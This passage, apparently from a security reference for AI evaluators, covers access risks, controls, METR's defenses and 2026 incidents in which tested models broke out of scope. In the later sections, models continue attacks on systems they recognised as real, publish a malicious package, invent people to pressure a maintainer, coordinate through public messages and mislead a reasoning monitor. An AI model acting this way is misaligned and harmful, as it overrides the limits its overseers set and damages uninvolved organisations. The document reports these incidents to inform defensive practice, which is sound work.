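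The query row is also very broad, covering both evaluators who see a model's word probabilities and those who see only its answers. Charnock and colleagues point out in their January paper on access levels that an evaluator with the probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture. Much less can be inferred from the answers alone. The matrix rates reconstruction as low for the whole row, which seems too low when the access includes probabilities.

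A dash in the matrix doesn't prove that a risk is absent. The matrix has a dash under credentials for environment and scaffolding access, but another table in the same paper lists API credentials as part of that access type and credential compromise as one of its risks. The credentials column is also hard to interpret because in most columns the access helps to cause the harm, while a stolen credential is how the attacker gets the access.

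Citations in the matrix indicate how strong the evidence is. The row for evaluation results and the columns for credentials and persistence have none. These cells matter most to a typical evaluator, and they rest on the judgment of the people consulted. Participants at a RUSI event in May had trouble separating existing threats from potential ones, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. An evaluator can reasonably use the matrix as a checklist of what to consider, but shouldn't divide its security budget according to the ratings alone.

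### The controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues sort their controls by risk category and by kind. Technical controls are features of a system, procedural controls are rules for what people do, and contractual controls are terms that both sides sign. The main ones are these:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarks in outputs; protected hardware for weights; environments that block exports | Session logs and review; API limits; rules for storing transcripts; staff screening | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
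| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; API access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete terms; ban on logging data for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning; limited access to training components | Coordinated disclosure; time-limited attack testing | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponization | Tiers of access by clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline in hours for reporting such abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
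| Accidental exposure | Protected hardware; tools that stop data leaving; secure workspaces | Security training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Incident notification; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication; hardware security keys; least privilege | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notification; security assessment before access |
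| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular access checks; offboarding steps | End dates for access; search for dormant accounts |

Multifactor authentication requires more than one proof of identity at login, and least privilege gives each person only the access their job needs. Neither is specific to AI. RUSI's June commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the concern that focusing on the most capable models may lead people to neglect these basic measures.

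The paper makes developers responsible for every technical control. Contractual and procedural controls are a joint responsibility, except for procedural controls against capability reconstruction, which fall to the developer. Making developers responsible for technical controls works well for model weights and servers, which they manage, but less well for evaluators' own systems. A developer can require hardware security keys for its API, but only the evaluator can require them for its staff's email and laptops.

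Joint responsibility also has a practical drawback, because each side may assume the other is doing the work. For example, the table assigns monitoring for unusual activity to both sides without specifying who watches the alerts at night. The two sides can avoid this by naming a person responsible for each joint control before access begins.

The table has no row for model manipulation, although that risk rates high for write access. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which appears under safety bypass. A developer could also let the evaluator modify a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers, then delete that copy, so that no change reaches the version other people use.

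The paper contains no measurements of how well any of these controls work, and its authors ask developers and evaluators to start collecting them.

### Working from access to controls

**Example: query access and a store of results**

Two rows of the matrix would apply to a small nonprofit that has three weeks of query access to a pre-release model, with the model's usual safeguards on, and keeps its unpublished results on its own server.

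In the query row, safety bypass is high; theft, weaponization, credentials and persistence are medium; and reconstruction and accidental exposure are low. In the results row, accidental exposure is high; reconstruction, safety bypass and credentials are medium; and manipulation and weaponization are low.

The paper doesn't explain how to combine rows. A cautious evaluator would take the higher rating in each column, which makes bypass and exposure high risks, manipulation a low risk, and everything else a medium risk.

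The developer may have asked the nonprofit to break the safeguards, so the high rating for bypass should be read as the risk that a thief does the same with a stolen key, or that a working method leaks. The paper's technical controls against bypass are of little use here because they deal with fine-tuning and other training access, which the nonprofit doesn't have. The nonprofit can still agree with the developer on a short access period and a disclosure procedure.

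The paper makes the developer responsible for preventing accidental exposure by providing secure workspaces and tools that stop data from leaving. But the results are on the nonprofit's server, so the nonprofit has to set up these protections itself unless the developer supplies the equipment.

Adding the controls for the medium risks produces a short list:

1. The developer issues a key that works only for the agreed tasks and expires on the last day.
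2. Researchers sign in with hardware security keys and don't share accounts.
3. The nonprofit limits the results server to project staff, blocks uploads to unapproved places and stores the API key elsewhere.
4. Researchers report any working bypass or dangerous ability to the developer through an agreed channel, within an agreed number of hours.
5. A named person checks the key's use for unfamiliar addresses, odd hours and unusual volume.
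6. The contract sets a deadline for reporting breaches and a date for deleting transcripts.

An evaluator that holds both the key and the results should keep them apart, although the paper doesn't list this as a control. A thief who found them together would have the model and instructions for breaking it. The matrix doesn't capture this combined risk because it rates each row separately.

The fifth item could conflict with a promise by the developer not to log the nonprofit's requests. As a compromise, the nonprofit could keep the full record while the developer keeps only the time, source and volume of requests. The developer might then notice a thief without seeing the test questions.

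Because the nonprofit has no access to model weights or fine-tuning, the method also lets it leave out protected hardware for weights and an isolated system for fine-tuning, both of which would be expensive for a small organization.

If the developer turns off the safeguards, weaponization should be rated high under the paper's definition, because the unfiltered model would be a primary means of attack. The matrix has no row for reduced safeguards, so on a literal reading the rating stays at medium. The nonprofit would have good reason to vet the staff who use the key without safeguards and to shorten the reporting deadline. It could also ask for a second key with safeguards on, and use the one without them only for tests that need it.

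## Building the evaluator's own defenses

An evaluator can buy most of the protection its own office needs, but it has to decide for itself who may see which model. METR has described in detail how it handled both as of February 17, 2026. It is a useful example because it is small, with about 30 staff when an accounting firm examined its controls, according to its *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025).

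METR has reported that in May 2026, hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its systems. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. METR saw them try logins in bulk, try to get access tokens, scan newly launched services and send phishing messages to staff. It hasn't said which of its controls stopped which attempt, so the matches below between attacks and controls are based on how the controls work.

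### How each control works

METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard for logging in with a cryptographic key stored on a small USB device, a laptop or a phone. When someone registers with a website, the device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The pair works only for that site's address, so a fake login page at another address gets nothing an attacker could use. A code sent by text message is weaker because the victim can type it into the fake page. FIDO2 also defeats credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites, because it doesn't use a password.

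FIDO2 protects only the login. Afterwards, the service issues a token that keeps the user logged in, and a thief who copies the token can get into the account without the key. METR's administrators have separate accounts enrolled in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which has stricter security for people hackers are likely to target.

Most METR services accept logins only from devices that METR has approved, so an attacker with a stolen login or token would usually need the employee's laptop as well. The rule also makes it harder for an employee to share a login with outsiders. Such sharing may be how a private group got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR manages its computers centrally and can install updates on all of them. Its policy is to apply critical security patches within three days and other patches within seven.

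An application allowlist is a list of the programs that may run on a computer. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malware won't start because it isn't on the list. The list works less well for researchers who write code, since an approved tool such as Python will usually run any script, including a malicious one. Browser extensions are another risk because some can read every page the user opens. METR therefore requires a separate Chrome profile for work and limits which extensions staff can add to it.

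A researcher's request to a model has to pass three checks:

1. The researcher logs in to METR's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to its internal systems.
2. The request goes to an address that only machines on the private network can reach.
3. A proxy, which is a server that passes requests on to the model, checks a token with every request to confirm that the sender has permission.

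Someone scanning the internet for new services wouldn't find these systems. An intruder who got onto the network would still need a valid token to use a model. A proxy can also hold the developer's API key, so researchers never need their own copy. This would have helped in March 2026, when thieves took a METR key from a researcher's personal cloud server, which METR's device and network rules did not protect.

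METR sends logs from most of its platforms to one monitoring system, which uses rules to check for hijacked accounts, unauthorized reading of data and odd behavior on laptops. Staff get automated messages asking them to confirm new logins, and the system escalates any alert that nobody has resolved after 12 hours. That may be soon enough for an odd calendar login, but an evaluator could set a much shorter limit for its most sensitive keys, because 12 hours is a long time for a thief to have access to a model without safeguards.

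METR also gets regular advice from outside security experts and carries out tests and audits at least once a year. Testers can find mistakes that undermine the other controls, such as an internal service that anyone on the internet can reach. But a yearly test won't catch flaws in services launched after it, so an evaluator should also test each public service before launch.

**Example: a researcher falls for a fake plug-in**

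An attacker emails a researcher a link to a copy of the evaluator's login page. The researcher tries to log in, but the FIDO2 key doesn't work there. The attacker then offers malware disguised as a plug-in for video calls. The allowlist blocks the program, so the attacker persuades the researcher to run it as a Python script.

The script copies a login token from the browser. When the attacker uses the token from another computer, most services reject it because they don't recognize the device. One older service has no device check, so it lets the attacker in. The attacker can read whatever that researcher can read there, which doesn't include other teams' transcripts. An alert about the new login gives the evaluator a chance to cancel the token.

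In this case the first three controls only slow the attacker down. The limit on what each researcher can see does more to contain the damage.

### Keeping secrets within the organization

METR's confidentiality policy mainly addresses leaks in conversation and through METR's own systems. It covers METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as its access to models. The policy assigns information to six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Each Slack channel and document has its level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

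Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and by default they call the developer the "playful-panda" lab. Constant use builds the habit, and an intruder who copied the messages would have to work out which company they were about. Apollo Research (2023) similarly planned internal tools that would show staff "model 1" instead of the developer's name. Codenames give only limited protection, because the dates and test results in a conversation can identify a model once its developer announces it.

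METR also makes a private copy of its evaluation code for each project, which only the project team can open. The code for its agents, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task, is public, so changes made there for an unreleased model could reveal the model's name or features. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it requests or see its replies and transcripts, so one hijacked account exposes only the projects its owner works on.

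New staff get one-to-one training that includes practice answering questions a journalist or a friend at another company might ask. Under the policy, they may point out that a developer's published safety framework lacks some component. They should avoid saying that no developer has a model close to doing a certain task, because a listener could take this as news about unreleased models. The policy also warns about meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms, poor soundproofing and bets on prediction markets.

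METR checks the backgrounds and references of the people it hires. This can expose an applicant with a false history, but it does little about an employee who takes a bribe years later. Restricting each project to a few people helps more in that case.

Finally, METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews their causes. It encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and it praises people who handle secrets carefully. The log depends on this encouragement because staff who expected punishment might not report lapses.

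### What the measures cost in speed

METR hasn't published figures on how much time its measures take. The costs below are inferences from how each one works.

| Measure | Likely cost to researchers |
|---|---|
| FIDO2 keys | Seconds per login; hours or days for someone who loses a key and has no spare |
| Approved devices | No work from a borrowed or home computer; new staff wait for a laptop |
| Application allowlist | A wait for approval of each new program |
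| Private network and token checks | Extra setup for scripts and cloud machines; tests stop if the proxy fails |
| Central monitoring | Occasional requests to confirm a login; false alarms for engineers |
| Annual testing | Very little, though engineers have to fix what testers find |
| Sensitivity levels and codenames | A moment's thought for each document or conversation |
| Private code copies | Time spent copying fixes from one version to another |
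| Restricted transcripts | Less help from colleagues in interpreting strange results |
| Mock questioning | Perhaps an hour or two for each new employee |
| Background checks | A few days' delay before someone starts |
| Log of slips | A few minutes per report, plus the review |

Restricting access to transcripts probably hinders evaluators the most, because it makes their work worse as well as slower. When fewer people read a model's transcripts, the team is more likely to miss or misjudge cases of cheating.

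Delays matter more when the developer allows little time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, usually within about 48 to 72 hours. A 12-hour wait for permission to install a program would use up a sixth to a quarter of that time. Evaluators under such pressure will be tempted to work around their own rules, so they should get approvals for programs, accounts and staff before the testing period begins.

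METR limits how much its information barriers slow its work by using them only for its two most sensitive categories and protecting the rest more lightly. This approach had mixed results in 2026. The key stolen in March gave access only to public models. METR lost a large amount of model credit but believes the thief got no sensitive data, which is roughly the trade-off it had accepted. In May, however, sensitive transcripts ended up in the wrong database and had only the lighter protection. An evaluator that protects some categories less strictly therefore needs an automatic check on where each transcript goes. The software could label every transcript with the model that produced it and block any transfer to a database not approved for that model.

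### What evaluators publish about their security

METR has published its full SOC 2 Type I report, which confirms only part of METR's account of its security. Because the report is Type I, it covers only the design of the controls, as of August 1, 2025. The examination covered the main evaluation platform but left out developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. It used only the security criteria, not the optional ones for confidentiality. The listed controls also allow logins with a password and a second factor, which is looser than METR's requirement for FIDO2. Readers have to rely on METR's own account of its codenames, private code copies and many other measures.

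Goodfire has stronger audit evidence but has published less about its methods. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* states that the auditor found no exceptions, or failures, in the controls it tested. Anyone can download the company's SOC 3 report, which summarizes the same audit, and the company accepts requests for the full report.

Apollo Research has become more open about its information security. In 2023 it declined to discuss its practices publicly, "for obvious reasons". *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, which Apollo published in 2025, listed strong authentication, role-based access, protection for computers and email, physical security and logging. Apollo described its strategy as "aligned with" SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and said it was working toward certification. An organization can call itself aligned without an outside check,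 so a developer should give the word little weight. An Apollo job advertisement sought someone to lead certification "as needed to meet partner requirements", which suggests that partners' demands affect how soon it gets certified.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, has published principles that deal mainly with protecting its tests and findings. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on questions it has shared. A model that did much better on the shared questions might have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make a leaked test easier to find. The principles don't describe how it protects its computers or keys.

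Irregular's published measures concern its test environments. After models reached real systems during its evaluations, it promised more manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security experts complained that its account left key questions unanswered, and the company did not say how many incidents there were in total.

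| Evaluator | Certificate or audit | Other published security information |
|---|---|---|
| METR | SOC 2 Type I, with the full report public | Detailed list of controls; excerpts from confidentiality policy; account of two incidents |
| Goodfire | SOC 2 Type II with no exceptions; public SOC 3 summary | Trust page |
| Apollo Research | Working toward SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 in November 2025 | Short list of controls; rules on secrecy of projects |
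| SecureBio | None mentioned in its principles | Rules for redaction and for protecting test questions |
| Irregular | Nothing published, as far as a web search shows | Changes to its test environments after incidents |
| Transluce | Nothing published, as far as a web search shows | Nothing published, as far as a web search shows |

An evaluator that doesn't publish its security policies may still have good security, and it may show those policies to developers in private. For its review of OpenAI's tests, Transluce will also use devices that OpenAI provides, so the security of its own systems matters less for that project.

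Apollo's earlier worry about helping attackers was reasonable, but it applies to some details more than others. An attacker who learns that METR uses FIDO2 learns mainly that stealing passwords is pointless. The supplier names in METR's audit report are more useful, because an attacker can imitate a supplier's emails. An evaluator can publish its audit results and the types of controls it uses, and share supplier names and settings only with developers.

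### An order of work for about 20 people

The order of steps below is this reference's own inference from METR's controls, the attacks METR has reported and what the other evaluators publish, because no source sets out an order for a small evaluator. It assumes an evaluator with about 20 staff, query access to unreleased models and no copies of model weights. A developer's contract may require some of the later steps sooner.

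Before it accepts a key to an unreleased model, the evaluator should do the following:

1. **Put one person in charge.** This can be an engineer who spends part of the week on security, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Both need the developer's emergency contact.
2. **List what the organization holds.** Staff should record every key, transcript store and outside service, then delete what nobody needs.
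3. **Move every account to one login system that accepts only FIDO2.** Each person needs two keys, in case one gets lost. Keys for 20 people should cost no more than a few thousand dollars.
4. **Issue managed laptops and ban work credentials from personal machines and cloud accounts.** The theft in March shows why the ban has to cover researchers who have no sensitive access.
5. **Keep developers' keys on a proxy or in a secure store.** Where the developer's system allows it, the evaluator should also set a spending limit and an alert for unusual use.
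6. **Decide who may work on the project, and give it a codename.** Only those people should be able to see its transcripts. They should have their confidentiality training, including mock questioning, before they get access.

These steps come first because they are fairly cheap and deal with stolen passwords, phishing and stray keys. They also limit what an intruder can reach. Three sensitivity levels are probably enough for an organization of this size. Apollo used three in its first policy (public, private and secret) and made every new project secret by default.

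Over the following three months or so, the evaluator should put its internal systems on a private network, collect its logs in one place and pay an outside firm to test the result. It should also write and rehearse a plan for responding to breaches. It should finish all of this before accepting a key to a model that has no safeguards.

The evaluator should also set rules for removing employees' access when they leave. METR's audit report allows up to three days. That is too long for someone who can use a model without safeguards, and a small organization can easily cancel such access the same day.

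The evaluator can postpone an allowlist for every laptop if it starts with the machines that handle sensitive projects. It can also postpone special encryption for individual documents and a more detailed set of sensitivity levels.

Certification can usually wait as well, because an audit of unfinished controls is of little use. But certification takes time. METR's auditor signed its report four and a half months after the date it examined, and a Type II report takes longer. An evaluator that expects a developer to ask for one should start keeping evidence early, such as records of access reviews and training.

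A full-time security specialist is the most expensive item. Goodfire's *Security Architect* advertisement offered $250,000 to $400,000 a year for a generalist in San Francisco, which would be a large expense for a nonprofit with 20 people. A part-time consultant can do much of the early work. METR hired a security lead only after its incidents in 2026. An evaluator that holds sensitive keys from several developers should probably hire a security lead sooner.

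METR's audit report gives a good idea of what to buy from other companies. METR pays for its login system (Auth0), device management (Kandji), VPN (Tailscale), log collection (Datadog), password storage (Bitwarden), background checks (Checkr) and compliance tracking software (Vanta). Amazon Web Services runs its servers and guards the buildings that house them. A smaller evaluator might also pay a monitoring company to answer alerts at night, since a staff of 20 can't realistically cover every hour.

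Each supplier creates its own risk. A device management service, for example, can install software on every laptop, so anyone who takes over its administrator account can do the same. The evaluator should protect these accounts first and review its suppliers at least once a year, as METR does.

The evaluator still has to do the work that depends on knowing its projects, because an outside company can't easily tell which transcripts came from an unreleased model or which researchers need to read them. METR runs its own model proxy and bases its evaluation platform on Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. A small evaluator could also build on Inspect and have its engineers focus on the rules for who can use each model and where each transcript goes.

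## Keeping the tested model inside the test environment

An evaluator that tests a model's hacking skills also has to stop the model from attacking anyone outside the test. In 2026, models attacked outsiders in tests at Irregular and at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and most of these cases came to light in July and August. Anthropic admitted afterwards that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic set rules for evaluators' test environments at the end of August, and OpenAI promised to set its own.

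In most of these tests, the evaluator runs a harness, a program that passes the task to the model on the developer's servers. The model replies with a command, which the harness runs on a computer inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The harness then returns the output, and the model chooses its next command. A long run repeats this hundreds of times. A model "gets out" when its commands reach a computer that the evaluator meant to keep off limits, though the model itself stays on the developer's servers. The evaluator therefore protects against this mainly by controlling the sandbox's network connections.

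### The intrusions traced to Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models broke into the systems of three real organizations. All three incidents involved test environments at Irregular.

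The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models, though they kept their safety training. The prompt included a false statement that the models had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

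In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognized in all four runs that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't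 noticed the intrusions.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The first search had missed the incident, and Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

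Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. For instance, Mythos 5 had taken the year 2026 on the system clocks as a sign that someone had staged the environment. When researchers replayed parts of that run with clearer signs that the network was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack.

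Three other developers had similar cases at Irregular. OpenAI reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) collects the news reports on the other two. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known since July but hadn't thought this called for public disclosure.

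Irregular says the problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. It attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that outside readers could not check any of Irregular's account. The developers' reports are therefore better evidence of what happened, although each covers only that developer's own models.

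### The 19 events at the AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately enabled the internet connection so that models could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, models took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

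These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the numbers are small and the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

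In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

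AISI gives several causes. The prompt listed the networks the models could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour, but by then the activity had gone on for up to three days.

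### Why Anthropic set rules for its partners

Anthropic found fault with its own work as well as Irregular's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), it admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had no reliable process for confirming that a sandbox was sealed, and its prompts set no explicit boundaries. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. One configuration error was therefore enough to let a model reach real companies.

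Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and resumed them with a set of practices for partners. It gives two reasons for treating these tests differently from ordinary use. First, evaluators' versions lack the filters on its public models, which would have blocked the behavior in the July report. Second, cyber tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so even rare misbehavior is likely to turn up.

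After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

### The practices and the failures they address

Anthropic explains the reasons for some of its practices. The other matches in this table are inferences from the incident reports.

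| Practice | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet by default; the only outside connection is to the model's API | Open internet access at Irregular and AISI |
| API keys kept outside the sandbox | No reported theft of an evaluator's key, but several models used credentials they found |
| Configuration check before every evaluation | Internet access at Irregular that neither company knew about |
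| Supervised attempts by the model to escape | OpenAI's internal test, where models got out through an unknown flaw |
| Confirmation that the task is solvable | Targets that models couldn't reach at Irregular; faulty prompts at AISI |
| Scope written as instructions | False statement about internet access in Anthropic's prompts; no rules for using the internet at AISI |
| Live monitoring that ends a run | Intrusions that went on for hours or days |

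**No internet and no keys.** Cutting off the internet would have prevented all the cases at Irregular and AISI, since none of those models had to break out of a sealed sandbox. It also makes it far less dangerous for a fictional company to share a name with a real one. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run because people constantly register new domains, but a model with no connection can't reach a real company even if the names match.

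The sandbox still needs a connection to the model, which could expose the API key. A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, so the model's commands never have access to it. This seems worth the effort, because in the incidents, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used credentials they came across.

**Checking the configuration.** Irregular's environments had let models onto the internet since at least January, and nobody noticed until July. To catch such a connection, someone has to try to connect from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails, because a written agreement that a test is offline wouldn't reveal it. Since a software update or a new scenario can reopen a connection, Anthropic wants a check before every evaluation. The evaluator could automate the check so that a run can't start until it passes.

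**Having the model test the sandbox.** Anthropic asks partners to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. They should instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise closely. The test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Ordinary runs are a slow way to find such flaws. If a model misbehaves in 1 run in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the evaluator instead tells the model to try to escape, every run tests the sandbox. A failed attempt doesn't prove the sandbox is secure, because the model may miss a flaw or hold back on purpose. An evaluator with a 48-to-72-hour deadline, like Irregular's, needs to do most of this work before the developer delivers the final model.

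Making sure a task can be solved within the permitted scope should make models less likely to go outside it, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another route. In September, Anthropic described a replica of a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Solvable tasks won't remove the problem, since some of the models AISI tested went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

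The January incident is also a reason to let the model give up on a task. Anthropic's published practices don't include a way to do this in ordinary runs, but an evaluator could add a command that ends the task and calls a person.

Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It also wants the limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the description becomes false, and the model may conclude that whatever it can reach is part of the simulation.

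There is some evidence that clues that an attack is unauthorized can deter certain models. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

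A monitor, which can be another model or a set of rules, should track the tested model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Irregular says that ordinary security tools work badly for this because they flag the hacking that the test is supposed to involve. Anthropic addresses this by giving the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish an attack on the practice server from an attack on someone else's server.

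When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A different set, which reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An evaluator should therefore have at least one rule that doesn't depend on the model's explanations, such as ending the run whenever a command contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. Anthropic tested the live monitors on cases it already knew about, so their success is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehavior.

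**Example: a practice server fails overnight**

An evaluator confirms that a task is solvable, then starts 2,000 runs. Overnight, the simulated database that holds the flag crashes. One model can't find the database and starts scanning for other machines.

The sandbox has no internet connection, so the scan can't reach anything outside it. The prompt tells the model to stay within a named network, and the monitor ends the run if the model tries an address beyond it. The engineer on call finds the crashed database and stops the other runs because they can't be solved either. Monday's check couldn't have caught the crash, so the evaluator adds an automatic test that pauses all runs whenever a target stops responding.

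### Who has to follow the practices

Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices. The practices apply in full whenever a partner runs cyber-related evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, are exempt. Anthropic follows the practices in its own tests and was preparing similar ones for partners that use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

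In August, Anthropic called these "best practices" that it had asked partners to commit to. By September, it called them requirements that partners must meet before running pre-release models without cyber safeguards. It hasn't published how it checks compliance or what happens to a partner that falls short. An evaluator should still treat them as a condition of access and keep records of its configuration checks and escape tests.

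The focus on cyber evaluations leaves out other tests that may need isolation. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. The evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so rules written for hacking tests might not have covered it. Evaluators would do better to base isolation on what the model can do with its tools, whatever the purpose of the test.

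Anthropic's list also doesn't explicitly require evaluators to isolate simultaneous runs from each other. AISI's agents exchanged messages over the public internet, which an offline sandbox would prevent. But Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions through a shared internal service. An evaluator should give each run its own copy of such services, or at least stop runs from writing to a shared one.

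### What came of the promised guidance

OpenAI said on August 4 that it would review third-party testing "in the coming weeks" and bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. A web search found no published outcome as of early December. OpenAI's October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, described moving its own training and evaluation to offline environments, but it concerns OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI still has no public list for evaluators comparable to Anthropic's, so evaluators need to ask for its expectations in writing.

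Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access. It gave no publication date in August, and a web search in early December finds no such paper. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on November 3 that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular had fixed this the same day. He presumably meant the day the company learned of the problem. Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process.

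AISI has been quicker to publish its changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. The institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

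Government agencies have also issued voluntary guidance that evaluators can use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers organizations that evaluate highly capable agents as well as those that train them. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The Australian guidance, published in November, adds credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown, neither of which is on Anthropic's list.

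### Isolation and realistic tests

The main objection to strict isolation is that it can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Real attackers use the internet to find tools, study their targets and look up known weaknesses. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without internet access. OpenAI similarly warns evaluators that a standardized harness can understate a model's ability if it leaves out features that help with the task. A developer that relied on such a result might release a model with safeguards that are too weak.

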